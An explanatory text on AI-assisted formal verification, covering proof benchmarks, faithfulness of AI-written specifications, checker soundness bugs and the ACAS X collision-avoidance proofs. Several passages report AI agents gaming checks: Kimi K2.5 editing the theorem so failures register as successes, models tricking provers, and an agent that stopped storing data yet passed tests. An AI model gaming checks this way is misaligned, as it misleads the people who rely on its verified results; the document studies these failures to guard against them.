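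The checker also has to make sure that the agent proved the right theorem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes, until the researchers added a check that restored the original text.

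A checker also makes it safe to try again, because the user can discard any result that fails the check. Retrying helps little, though, with problems that the model almost never solves. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the open model GPT-OSS-120B could write verified versions of 77 textbook algorithms. In Dafny, the model solved 13.5% of them in an average run and 28.6% in at least one of ten runs. If every problem had been equally hard, ten independent runs would have solved about 77% of them.

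### Agents that write code with proofs

When the result is a program, the certificate is a proof that the program meets its specification, and the language's own verifier checks it. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use *vericoding* to mean writing both the program and the proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). The specifications came from older benchmarks, programming problems and software library documentation, and language models translated many of them from one language to another.

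Each of nine models had five attempts at most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Tasks solved in 2025 | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| by at least one of the nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| by the best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |

No single agent achieved the rates in the first row, which are the ones people usually quote. The Lean figures also leave out 4,006 tasks that Bursuc and colleagues reported separately because those tasks had weaker specifications.

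The Lean figures became outdated within months. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, repeated the experiment on 423 of the Lean tasks. Using the 2025 method with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved the year before. Yao then switched reasoning on and gave the model its earlier attempts and a search tool for Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks with 10 calls per task and 95.0% with 50. The 10-call run cost about 15 cents per task. The 50-call run used twice as many tokens, so it probably cost about 30 cents per task. Both figures assume that rereading earlier text is free, so the real cost was somewhat higher.

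Yao also built a tree search, in which a parent agent reads its subagents' attempts and decides whether to continue one of them or start a new one in another direction. In an early version, each new subagent started with an almost empty memory and spent most of its calls looking up lemmas that others had already found. The final version let subagents inherit earlier work and solved 88.2% of the tasks, using about as many tokens as the plain agent. On the 62 hardest tasks, which concern arithmetic with very large numbers, tree search was slightly ahead of the plain agent after 20 calls but well behind after 50, when it had solved 72.6% and the plain agent 87.1%. Yao's explanation is that the hardest proofs need long, uninterrupted work on one approach.

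Sosso and colleagues tested three agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small Lean tasks with human-written reference specifications. For each task, the agent has to write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove it correct. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 task. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59, and most of its remaining failures were due to errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers agreed with every finding.

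GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 92.3% of the 78 tasks without such defects, Claude Opus 4.6 for 89.7% and Kimi K2.5 for 67.9%. A typical proof attempt with Claude cost $1.17. The average was higher, at $2.26, because attempts that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11 each.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) went further with EasyProver, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An agent can give a lemma to a child agent, which can give parts of it to its own children, and each child returns only useful findings to its parent. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. EasyProver settled 597 of 600 statements from existing verification projects, proving 588 and refuting 9. A refutation is also a certificate, because it shows that the statement was false and no agent could have proved it.

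Because the older benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues created a harder one, AEGIS. One agent writes Rust programs that solve problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and a tool translates the programs into Lean. Another agent writes statements about each translated program, and EasyProver tries to prove or refute them. They produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 statements this way, without human experts writing specifications.

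EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 sampled statements and proved 1,054 of them, or 52.7%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The sample excluded statements that tests had already refuted and those the agent had written to be false. For nearly all of the others, EasyProver found neither a proof nor a refutation. Some of them may be false, so 52.7% probably understates the share of true statements it can prove.

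| Test | Tasks | Source of the specifications | Success rate | Budget or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best model in Lean | 2,361 | mixed, many translated by language models | 17.9% | five attempts at most tasks |
| Yao, plain agent | 423 | people, with 234 translated by language models | 95.0% | 50 calls, roughly 30 cents per task |
| Yao, tree search | 423 | the same | 88.2% | 50 calls, about as many tokens |
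| Sosso and colleagues, Claude | 78 | people | 89.7% | $1.17 for a typical proof attempt |
| Ganguly and colleagues, AEGIS | 2,000 | an AI agent | 52.7% | 30 minutes per statement |

These rates are not directly comparable. In AEGIS and most of EasyProver's other tests, the program already exists and the agent can't change it. In vericoding, an agent can choose a program that is easy to prove correct.

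Progress in Dafny has been similar. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built AxDafny, a system that verified 725 of the 782 programs in the DafnyBench benchmark. On a new set of 250 competition problems, they found that verification and ordinary tests measure different things. A program can be correct but too slow for the tests, or it can pass the tests although nobody has found a proof.

### Why the rates differ between languages

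Lean can express more than the logic that Dafny's solver handles by itself, but the 2025 rates don't show that this expressiveness makes verification harder, because the mix of tasks and the quality of the translations also differed between the languages. In Bursuc and colleagues' results, the ranking of the languages changes from one set of tasks to the next. On arithmetic with large numbers, the models together solved 13% in Lean and only 5% in Verus.

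Zhao and colleagues removed most of this problem by having experts write equivalent specifications of each of the 77 algorithms in all three languages. The table shows the share of tasks solved after a language model filtered out programs that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
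| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny's lead remains, so differences in the content of the specifications can't explain it. Automation is a better explanation, because Dafny leaves most of the proof search to an SMT solver, whereas in Lean the model has to guide the proof in more detail. Expressiveness still matters indirectly, because no solver can handle everything Lean can express.

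Dafny also requires less proof because its ordinary integers are unbounded. A Verus program uses machine integers, so its proof must show that they never overflow. Dafny is convenient, but its users have to trust the whole SMT solver, and Zhao and colleagues note that such solvers have a history of bugs.

Training data probably explains much of the remaining difference. Gemini often failed in Lean because it cited lemmas that don't exist, and in Verus because it got the syntax wrong. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had been trained on a lot of Lean mathematics but little verified Lean code, and Verus is newer than Dafny. Yao's results support this, since GPT-5.4 did far better on the same Lean tasks once it could reason, learn from its mistakes and look up lemmas.

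Even within one language, some kinds of specification are much harder to prove than others. In AEGIS, EasyProver proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. One of the weaker theorems is about a program that sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately. It states only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, yet it needed a 336-line proof file for 67 lines of Rust. The longest proof, with 1,167 lines for a 55-line program, compares two runs of the program, as the hyperproperties described earlier do.

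### Which work admits certificates

Certificates work when someone can state the requirement formally and the agent can supply evidence that a program can check. The staffing plan and the refund calculation meet both conditions, as does much of mathematics and programming.

Claims that a result is the best possible need extra evidence. Suppose an agent has to load three crates of 600 kilograms each into as few vans as possible, and each van carries 1,000 kilograms. A plan with three vans shows that three are enough, but not that two are too few. The total weight of 1,800 kilograms doesn't rule out two vans, since they can carry 2,000 kilograms. The agent can complete the certificate by pointing out that no two crates fit in the same van.

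Some correct results have no known certificate. Two of CLEVER's tasks depend on unsolved problems in mathematics. In one, the program must apply the Collatz rule until it reaches 1. The rule halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. The program is easy to write, but proving that it always finishes would prove the Collatz conjecture.

A certificate can't establish that a kettle is broken, because the photograph and the customer's message don't prove it. If the warehouse inspects the kettle and signs a report, a checker can confirm the signature, but that only shows who wrote the report. The theorem still has to assume that the inspection was right. A certificate also can't establish that a reply is helpful or a summary is fair, because the shop has no formula for either.

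Like a monitor, a checker can't make the agent act, and it can enforce the daily budget only if it remembers earlier payments.

A certificate for a program covers much more than a certificate for a single answer, because it holds for every future run. The shop could ask an agent to write the code that calculates refunds, check the proof once, and use the code for every order. Agents now do well on small, self-contained functions like one that calculates a refund. A whole harness is harder because it stores data and handles several requests at once. AEGIS excludes programs that keep state between calls, and most tasks in the other benchmarks are single functions. *Vero* (2026) deals with whole repositories of verified software, which is closer to what the shop would need.

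## How a checked proof can still mislead

When a proof checker accepts a theorem about the refund agent, the theorem should follow from its definitions and assumptions. The shop can still lose money if the specification doesn't match what the shop intended, if the formal model differs from the code that runs, or if the checker has accepted an invalid proof. AI systems now often write the specification and the model as well as the proof, so people may not notice an error in either as long as everything compiles.

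### Specifications that say something else

Suppose someone reasons that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is wrong, because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 3ˣ = 45. Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, turned this step into the theorem that for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is true and has a valid proof. When the step had the correct value, 45, Kimina let x be any real number.

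In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this a *silent correction*. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct, had a language model introduce an error into a copy of each, and gave both versions to eight translation systems. An automated prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. A system had made a silent correction if the prover could prove its translation of a wrong step. All four models trained specifically for translation did this often. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, also made the most silent corrections on the harder problems, probably because its training favored statements with proofs. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer.

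This method can detect only errors that change whether a statement is true. A system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

The loop that repairs compiler errors can also silently correct mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the loop fixed the student's mistake to make the statement compile.

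*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how Lean's error messages affect a model's translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 points out of 10. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 were faithful. With the error messages, 203 compiled and 127 were faithful. The messages almost tripled the number of faithful translations, but they also raised the number that compiled without being faithful from 9 to 76. An agent that could also search Lean's library and request drafts from another model produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements and faithful ones for 57.7%. People reviewed all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were not judged faithful, and confirmed 54 as errors.

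One of these errors shows how hard they can be to see. The textbook says that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks the same, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions, so the translated statement is false. Three people reviewed this translation and gave it 10, 5 and 2 points. Lean similarly defines division by zero as zero, which could easily affect a formula for refunds.

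Newer models do much better on these statements. Without tools, 94% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% from each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations more closely and found real errors in only 4, although Opus was partly reviewing its own work. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, translating textbook mathematics is no longer the main difficulty.

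The available results for programs are worse, although most come from older models. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right and the other leading models got between 51% and 58%, often failing on problems for which they could write a correct program.

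In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined programs for which AI systems had written both the contract and the proof. One function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. Its contract requires the result to be as short as the shortest list, but doesn't require it to come from the collection. For the collection [1, 2] and [3], the contract therefore allows [9]. Only 42.3% of the programs that the verifier accepted passed three further checks of their contracts. The rest are not all wrong, because one check counts a failed attempt to prove two contracts equivalent as a problem. The tests of concrete inputs and outputs, which give firmer evidence, rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs.

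In *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), agents received a Python program and had to write a Lean version, choose theorems about it and prove them. Every file from Codex and Claude Code compiled, but on a scale from 0 to 1, their theorems scored only about 0.10 for equivalence with those approved by human curators. This score probably understates the quality of the agents' theorems, since an agent can choose useful ones that the curators didn't. A language model also assigned the score, and a similar automated judge agreed only moderately with human raters.

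Some errors help the agent finish its task. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open models add specifications to C programs so that a prover can verify a given property. The models' measured accuracy fell by about 20% when Xu and colleagues excluded answers that tricked the prover or ignored constraints in the code.

A specification can also omit a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. A proof would not have prevented this if its specification covered only what the tests covered, for example that a program can read back what it has just written. The specification would have to describe what data remains after a restart, as the xv6 theorem does for power failures.

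### Reviewing a specification

The obvious remedy is to have an expert read the specification. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. An expert sees at once that this is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

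Reading a statement takes far longer when it relies on many new definitions. The AI company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense for a theorem like this one, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. The same argument would be weak for a refund policy, because leaving a rule out of a specification usually makes it easier to prove.

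Language models can review specifications much more cheaply, but Agarwal and colleagues found that a model used as a judge missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught. Judges also raise false alarms, which become a bigger problem as the specifications improve. Let e be the share of specifications that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of rejections that are real errors is then

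e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose m and f are both 10%, so the judge accepts 10% of wrong specifications and rejects 10% of right ones. If 30% of the specifications are wrong, 79% of those the judge rejects are actually wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. Out of 1,000 specifications, the judge then rejects 9 wrong ones and 99 right ones, and a person has to read all 108 to find the 9.

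Another remedy is to test the specification on cases with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete inputs and outputs. They illustrate the four kinds of test with a task to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero:

| Test case | The specification should | Example of a specification that fails |
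|---|---|---|
| valid input | accept it | requires strictly increasing numbers, so it rejects 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| invalid input | reject it | checks only the length, so it accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
| correct output | accept it | doesn't allow the answer "not found" |
| wrong output | reject it | accepts any position of 20, not just the first |

Many of the test cases came from contestants who had looked for inputs that break other people's programs, and these cases exposed faults that the official tests missed. The shop could build similar tests from old refund claims that a manager has already decided, plus copies of those claims with wrong amounts. If the specification requires only that a refund not exceed the price, it will accept a $10 refund for a broken $40 kettle, and the test will reveal the missing rule. Collecting such cases is easy if the shop has good records, but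 the tests cover only situations that someone has thought of. In *VerusEval*, only 63.2% of the contracts that passed the tests were provably equivalent to the reference contract.

An automated prover can look for problems without known answers. For a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q, three questions are useful:

- Does any input satisfy P? If not, every program meets the contract. This would expose the impossible assumption 3ˣ = 5.
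- Does any output violate Q? If not, the contract requires nothing.
- Does Q allow two different outputs for the same input? If the policy is supposed to determine the exact refund, the answer should be no.

Wang and colleagues include the first two questions in their checks. Asking the third would show that both $10 and $40 satisfy the price rule. These searches take mostly computer time, but the prover may fail to answer a question, and a contract can pass all three checks while specifying the wrong amount for every order.

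If a trusted specification already exists, a prover can compare the new one with it. Let P₀ and Q₀ be the trusted conditions. Wang and colleagues try to prove four implications:

P₀ ⇒ P, Q ⇒ Q₀, P ⇒ P₀, Q₀ ⇒ Q

The first two show that the new contract guarantees at least as much as the trusted one, and all four together show that the contracts are equivalent. In the example with the shortest list, Q ⇒ Q₀ fails because [9] satisfies Q but not Q₀. The engineer can use the direction of the failure to decide where to look first.

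Checking whether an AI-written contract is equivalent to a trusted reference contract is the most thorough comparison because it covers all inputs, but an expert has to write the reference. *VeriEquivBench* notes that this work has limited existing benchmarks to a few hundred simple problems. Reference contracts can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they added a missing guarantee to one reference contract, 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected version.

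No trusted version exists for a new refund policy. The shop would probably do best to start with tests on old claims and the automated searches, then have a person read what remains unclear. None of this helps with requirements that have no agreed formal statement.

### Models that don't match the code

A proof about the wrong program can mislead even if the specification is perfect. Suppose an AI system writes a Lean model of the refund harness but leaves out the code that resends a payment after a timeout. A correct proof may then show that no customer receives two refunds in the model, even though the harness can still send two.

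Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, measure how often AI-written models fit real code. They use eleven systems, from simple locks to databases that run on several computers, and have language models describe them in TLA+. The evaluation has four stages:

1. Is the model valid TLA+?
2. Can a model checker run it without errors?
3. Does it allow what the real system did in recorded runs?
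4. Does it satisfy the safety and liveness properties expected of the system?

For the third stage, the current version splits each recording into triples of a state, an action and the next state. The model checker then tests whether the TLA+ version of the action can lead from the first state to the second.

*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article for the operating-systems group SIGOPS, reports that leading models score close to 100% on syntax but average only about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on the expected properties. When asked to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, Claude produced a specification from the paper that introduced Etcd's protocol, with almost nothing specific to Etcd.

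Another example is ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude's model of the election kept both, so later steps could count a server twice. The model also ignored messages from a later election round, whereas a real server updates its own round number and then processes the message. A proof about this model would therefore cover elections that can't happen in the real system and omit some that routinely do.

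The averages are for language models working alone. Specula, an agent that the same team built for this task, gets full scores for agreement and properties on all the current systems. That is a big improvement, but a full score means only that the model fits the recorded runs. In one test, the recorded runs never used one of a lock's operations, so the comparison did not test that operation.

Mechanical translation connects the model more closely to the code. Aeneas, for example, translates Rust programs into Lean, and Lorica reports that Microsoft researchers use it to verify parts of the company's cryptographic library. Such a tool applies fixed rules, so an engineer can fix a mistake in every translation by correcting the rule that caused it. Tolmach and Klaus contrast this with a language model, whose mistakes someone has to find and fix one by one.

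Building the translator takes the most work and requires an exact definition of the programming language. The translator also becomes part of the trusted base unless someone proves it correct. The translated model contains all the details of the code, which usually makes proofs longer than for a simplified model. An alternative that takes less work, also recommended by Tolmach and Klaus, is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some errors but doesn't prove that the model and the program agree.

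OSS-Verify and the xv6 project prove theorems about the compiled program, so they don't need to translate its source code. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this approach removes the compiler and the programming language from the trusted base. OSS-Verify still depends on models of the processor and of Linux, which need checking too.

### Checkers that accept false proofs

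On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately developed checker, accepted it, according to the computer-security site Openwall (2026). Kumar had found a bug in how the kernel handles certain data types and combined it with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug, the one mentioned at the start, on July 28.

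The bug got past Lean's usual defense against dishonest proofs. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean checks it, and a malicious program can interfere with the checking. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and checks the exported proof separately. Comparator would have protected against another kernel bug from the same month, which Lean's release notes (2026) credit to Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kumar's proof was still accepted after export because the fault was in the kernel's rules.

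Running several checkers helps only if they have different bugs. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, probably shares some bugs with the official kernel because its developers derived it from the kernel's code, according to Lean's page about it. Flaws outside the kernel can also make a bad proof look correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a flaw in a function for cutting up text.

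De Moura expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted by Openwall). AIs also help developers find these bugs first. A proof about the refund harness written in good faith is unlikely to trigger one by accident, so checker bugs seem a much smaller risk than wrong specifications. Checker bugs matter more if an agent gets a reward for every proof that Lean accepts.

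Buzzard recommends a few tests before anyone relies on the phrase "checked in Lean", the first of which is to find the main theorem in the Lean code and compare it with the claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of these 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the paper's main result.

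The reader should then compile the code, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Has the main effort moved to specification?

Tolmach and Klaus say that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but many others share it. De Moura told Lorica, more cautiously, that the emphasis may shift toward writing specifications and checking whether they capture what people want.

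AI models have clearly improved more at proof than at writing specifications, although the test tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. In *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, OpenAI's o3 wrote good specifications for 52.3% of the tasks but completed only about 5% of the proofs. In Yao's later experiments, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved programs for 95.0% of 423 tasks, while the best result for specifications in *Verus-SpecGym* was 77.8%.

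Proof is still a bottleneck in some settings. In *VeriBench*, where the agents had an hour to formalize an existing program, Codex proved only 24% of the theorems it stated, and Claude Code proved 11%. In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to plan the proof and correct the agents' choice of abstractions. This work is separate from both writing the specification and filling in proof steps.

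Specification can become a larger share of the work without taking more time, so the claim is also easy to misread as meaning that specifications now take more work. The seL4 team spent about half a person-year on writing specifications and 11 on the two refinement proofs, so specification took about 4% of the total. If agents had done 95% of the proof work, people would have spent 0.55 person-years on proof, and specification would have made up almost half of their work.

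Total specification work may well be rising too, because people now verify far more software. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Readers used to trust claims of verification partly because they came after years of expert work and peer review, and reviewers can't examine a thousand times as many projects as closely.

The claim seems right for small programs, and for large projects with good agents, as long as "specification" includes the formal model and its review. This is still a judgment, because none of the AI-assisted projects described here separates the hours people spent on specifications from those spent on proofs. The xv6 record, the most detailed, lists prompts and tokens instead of hours. Lines of specification are a poor substitute for hours, because the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is wrong and an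 expert can read a thousand routine lines quickly.

The simplest useful evidence would be a time log with separate entries for writing the specification, reviewing it, checking the model against the code and guiding the proof. But a reviewer who quickly approves everything would look efficient in such a log, so a study also has to measure how many errors reviewers find.

Researchers could plant errors in specifications that experts have already approved, by removing a precondition, adding an assumption that nothing satisfies, or changing the order of "for every" and "there exists". *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of the last kind, using the theorem that a continuous function reaches its maximum on certain sets. The theorem means that there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Reversing the order gives the statement that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which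 is trivially true because x can be y.

Each reviewer would receive both altered and unaltered specifications, and the researchers would record the time spent, the errors found and the false alarms. DeepMind ran a loosely similar test of its Signal proof, but it planted the bugs in the code and didn't measure how long a person takes to notice a weak specification.

Repeating the experiment with specifications of different lengths would show how review effort grows with length. Review will stay manageable if doubling a specification's length only doubles the time needed to find 90% of its errors. If the time quadruples, as the quadratic finding suggests it does for proofs, large specifications will soon take too long to review properly. The shop could also count customer complaints that reveal a mistake in an approved specification, since those are errors its reviewers missed.

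## Whether behaviour in the wider world can be specified

An engineer can correct a faulty specification only if a correct one exists. Some requirements have no agreed formal statement, and many environments have no model accurate enough to prove much from. Aircraft collision avoidance has neither problem, because "too close" is easy to define and the laws of motion are well known.

### A proof about two aircraft

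ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's new collision avoidance system, is related to the ACAS Xu networks described earlier. The version for large aircraft tells the pilot only how fast to climb or descend. It takes its advice from a huge table of scores, which its designers computed by weighing collision risk against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The other aircraft, called the *intruder*, must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

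Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, determined when such advice is safe. They used KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. In their simplest model, the two aircraft fly straight toward each other:

r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a

Here r is the horizontal distance, c the constant closing speed and h the height of the intruder above the pilot's own aircraft. The pilot's aircraft climbs at speed v relative to the intruder, and the pilot chooses the acceleration a. If the advice is to climb at speed u or faster, the model requires that at every moment the aircraft is either already climbing that fast (v ≥ u) or accelerating upward at b or more (a ≥ b), where b is normally a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, g.

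The slowest climb that follows this advice reaches the height

- H(t) = vt + bt²/2 until the aircraft reaches speed u
- H(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2b) after that

where v is the speed at the start. A pilot who follows the advice in any other way is at or above H(t), so the advice is safe if

∀t ≥ 0: |r − ct| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100

At every future moment, the intruder must be either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the slowest permitted climb.

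For example, if both aircraft are flying level at the same height and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the slowest permitted climb gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe if the intruder needs longer than that to come within 500 feet. This assumes the pilot reacts at once. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) allow a delay of five seconds, during which the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction at up to g/3. The aircraft could then lose more than 300 feet before it starts to climb, and the same advice is provably safe only if the intruder is at least about 30 seconds away.

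*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in a compact form, where L is the condition for safe advice:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part in square brackets is a loop. On each pass, the system either issues new advice that satisfies L or does nothing, then the pilot chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. If L and a few simple conditions hold at the start, the aircraft do not collide, however many times the loop repeats.

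The phrase "for every t" in the condition suits a proof but makes the condition slow to evaluate. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also wrote the condition as a list of cases without that phrase, and proved the two versions equivalent. They had first tried to prove safety directly from the list of cases, which was much harder. Most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic with up to 18 variables. Mathematica, a commercial program, does some of this arithmetic and is therefore part of the trusted base.

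### Where the advice differed

The theorem doesn't establish whether ACAS X gives safe advice. To find out, Jeannin and colleagues checked the 648 billion situations in the system's table against the proved conditions, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They looked for situations where the system's advice failed its condition but some other advice would have passed.

They first checked the 196 billion situations in which ACAS X had not yet given the pilot any advice, and found about 15 billion conflicts. In one of them, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the closing speed is 200 feet per second. If neither aircraft changes course, the pilot's aircraft is about 560 feet above the intruder when they pass 20 seconds later. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to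 climb. If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft gains about 68 feet while the intruder descends 500, so they pass about 32 feet apart.

The designers of ACAS X considered many of these conflicts false alarms. To avoid disturbing the pilot, the system often starts with mild advice and strengthens or reverses it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition, which also accepts advice that the system can still correct in time. This reduced the number of conflicts to between 32 million and 899 million out of 648 billion, depending on how quickly and how sharply pilots react.

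In one of the remaining conflicts, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart in height, and ACAS X advises the pilot to keep descending. The pilot's aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the fastest descent ACAS X can advise is 2,500, which isn't enough to get clear of the intruder. Advice to climb would have prevented the conflict.

Not every conflict is dangerous, since both conditions also reject some safe advice. In at least 10 billion other situations, no available advice met the proved condition. Sometimes this is unavoidable, as when two aircraft are too close for any maneuver to help.

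The comparison is a very thorough test of the table rather than a proof about it. In flight, ACAS X calculates scores for situations between the table's entries, and the comparison didn't cover those. The ACAS X team had independently found the "do not climb" problem by simulation. The proof's main advantage was an exact standard to test against, which the team can reuse for new versions of the table.

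### What an environment model must contain

The refund agent needs the same kinds of information in its environment model as the aircraft do:

| Part of the model | Collision avoidance | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| state | distance, heights and speeds | orders, claims and payments |
| how the state changes | equations of motion | what the database and payment service do with each request |
| what others may do | the intruder flies straight | customers may write anything |
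| what the agent can observe | exact positions and speeds | messages and records, but not the kettle itself |
| delays | the pilot reacts within five seconds | the payment service may time out |
| what counts as failure | less than 500 feet and 100 feet apart | paying too much, too little or the wrong person |

The aircraft model allows every acceleration that follows the advice, so the theorem holds whichever one the pilot chooses. An environment model can therefore be useful without predicting exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that can happen.

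The assumption that the intruder flies straight is harder to justify, since real pilots turn and change height. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes it by treating the encounter as a game, much like the payment game described earlier. The paper proves that the pilot has a winning strategy even if the intruder makes the worst possible choices within certain limits. These limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee safety if the intruder can manoeuvre better than the pilot's own aircraft, so a model that allows too much is accurate but can't be used to prove safety.

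### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, for giving AI systems guarantees of this kind. Its three parts are a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model. The ACAS X project has similar parts: its equations of motion, its definition of a near-collision, and KeYmaera X.

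In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called provably safe systems the only path to controllable general AI. They proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the testing library Hypothesis, criticizes this idea in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

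The best reply is that a vague model can still be useful, as the aircraft model is. But aircraft have known limits on acceleration, and nobody knows comparable limits on what an unfamiliar DNA sequence can do in a human body. A cautious model would therefore have to treat almost every new sequence as possibly harmful. Engineers could prove that a machine never makes a sequence from a list of known pathogens, a much weaker but still useful guarantee.

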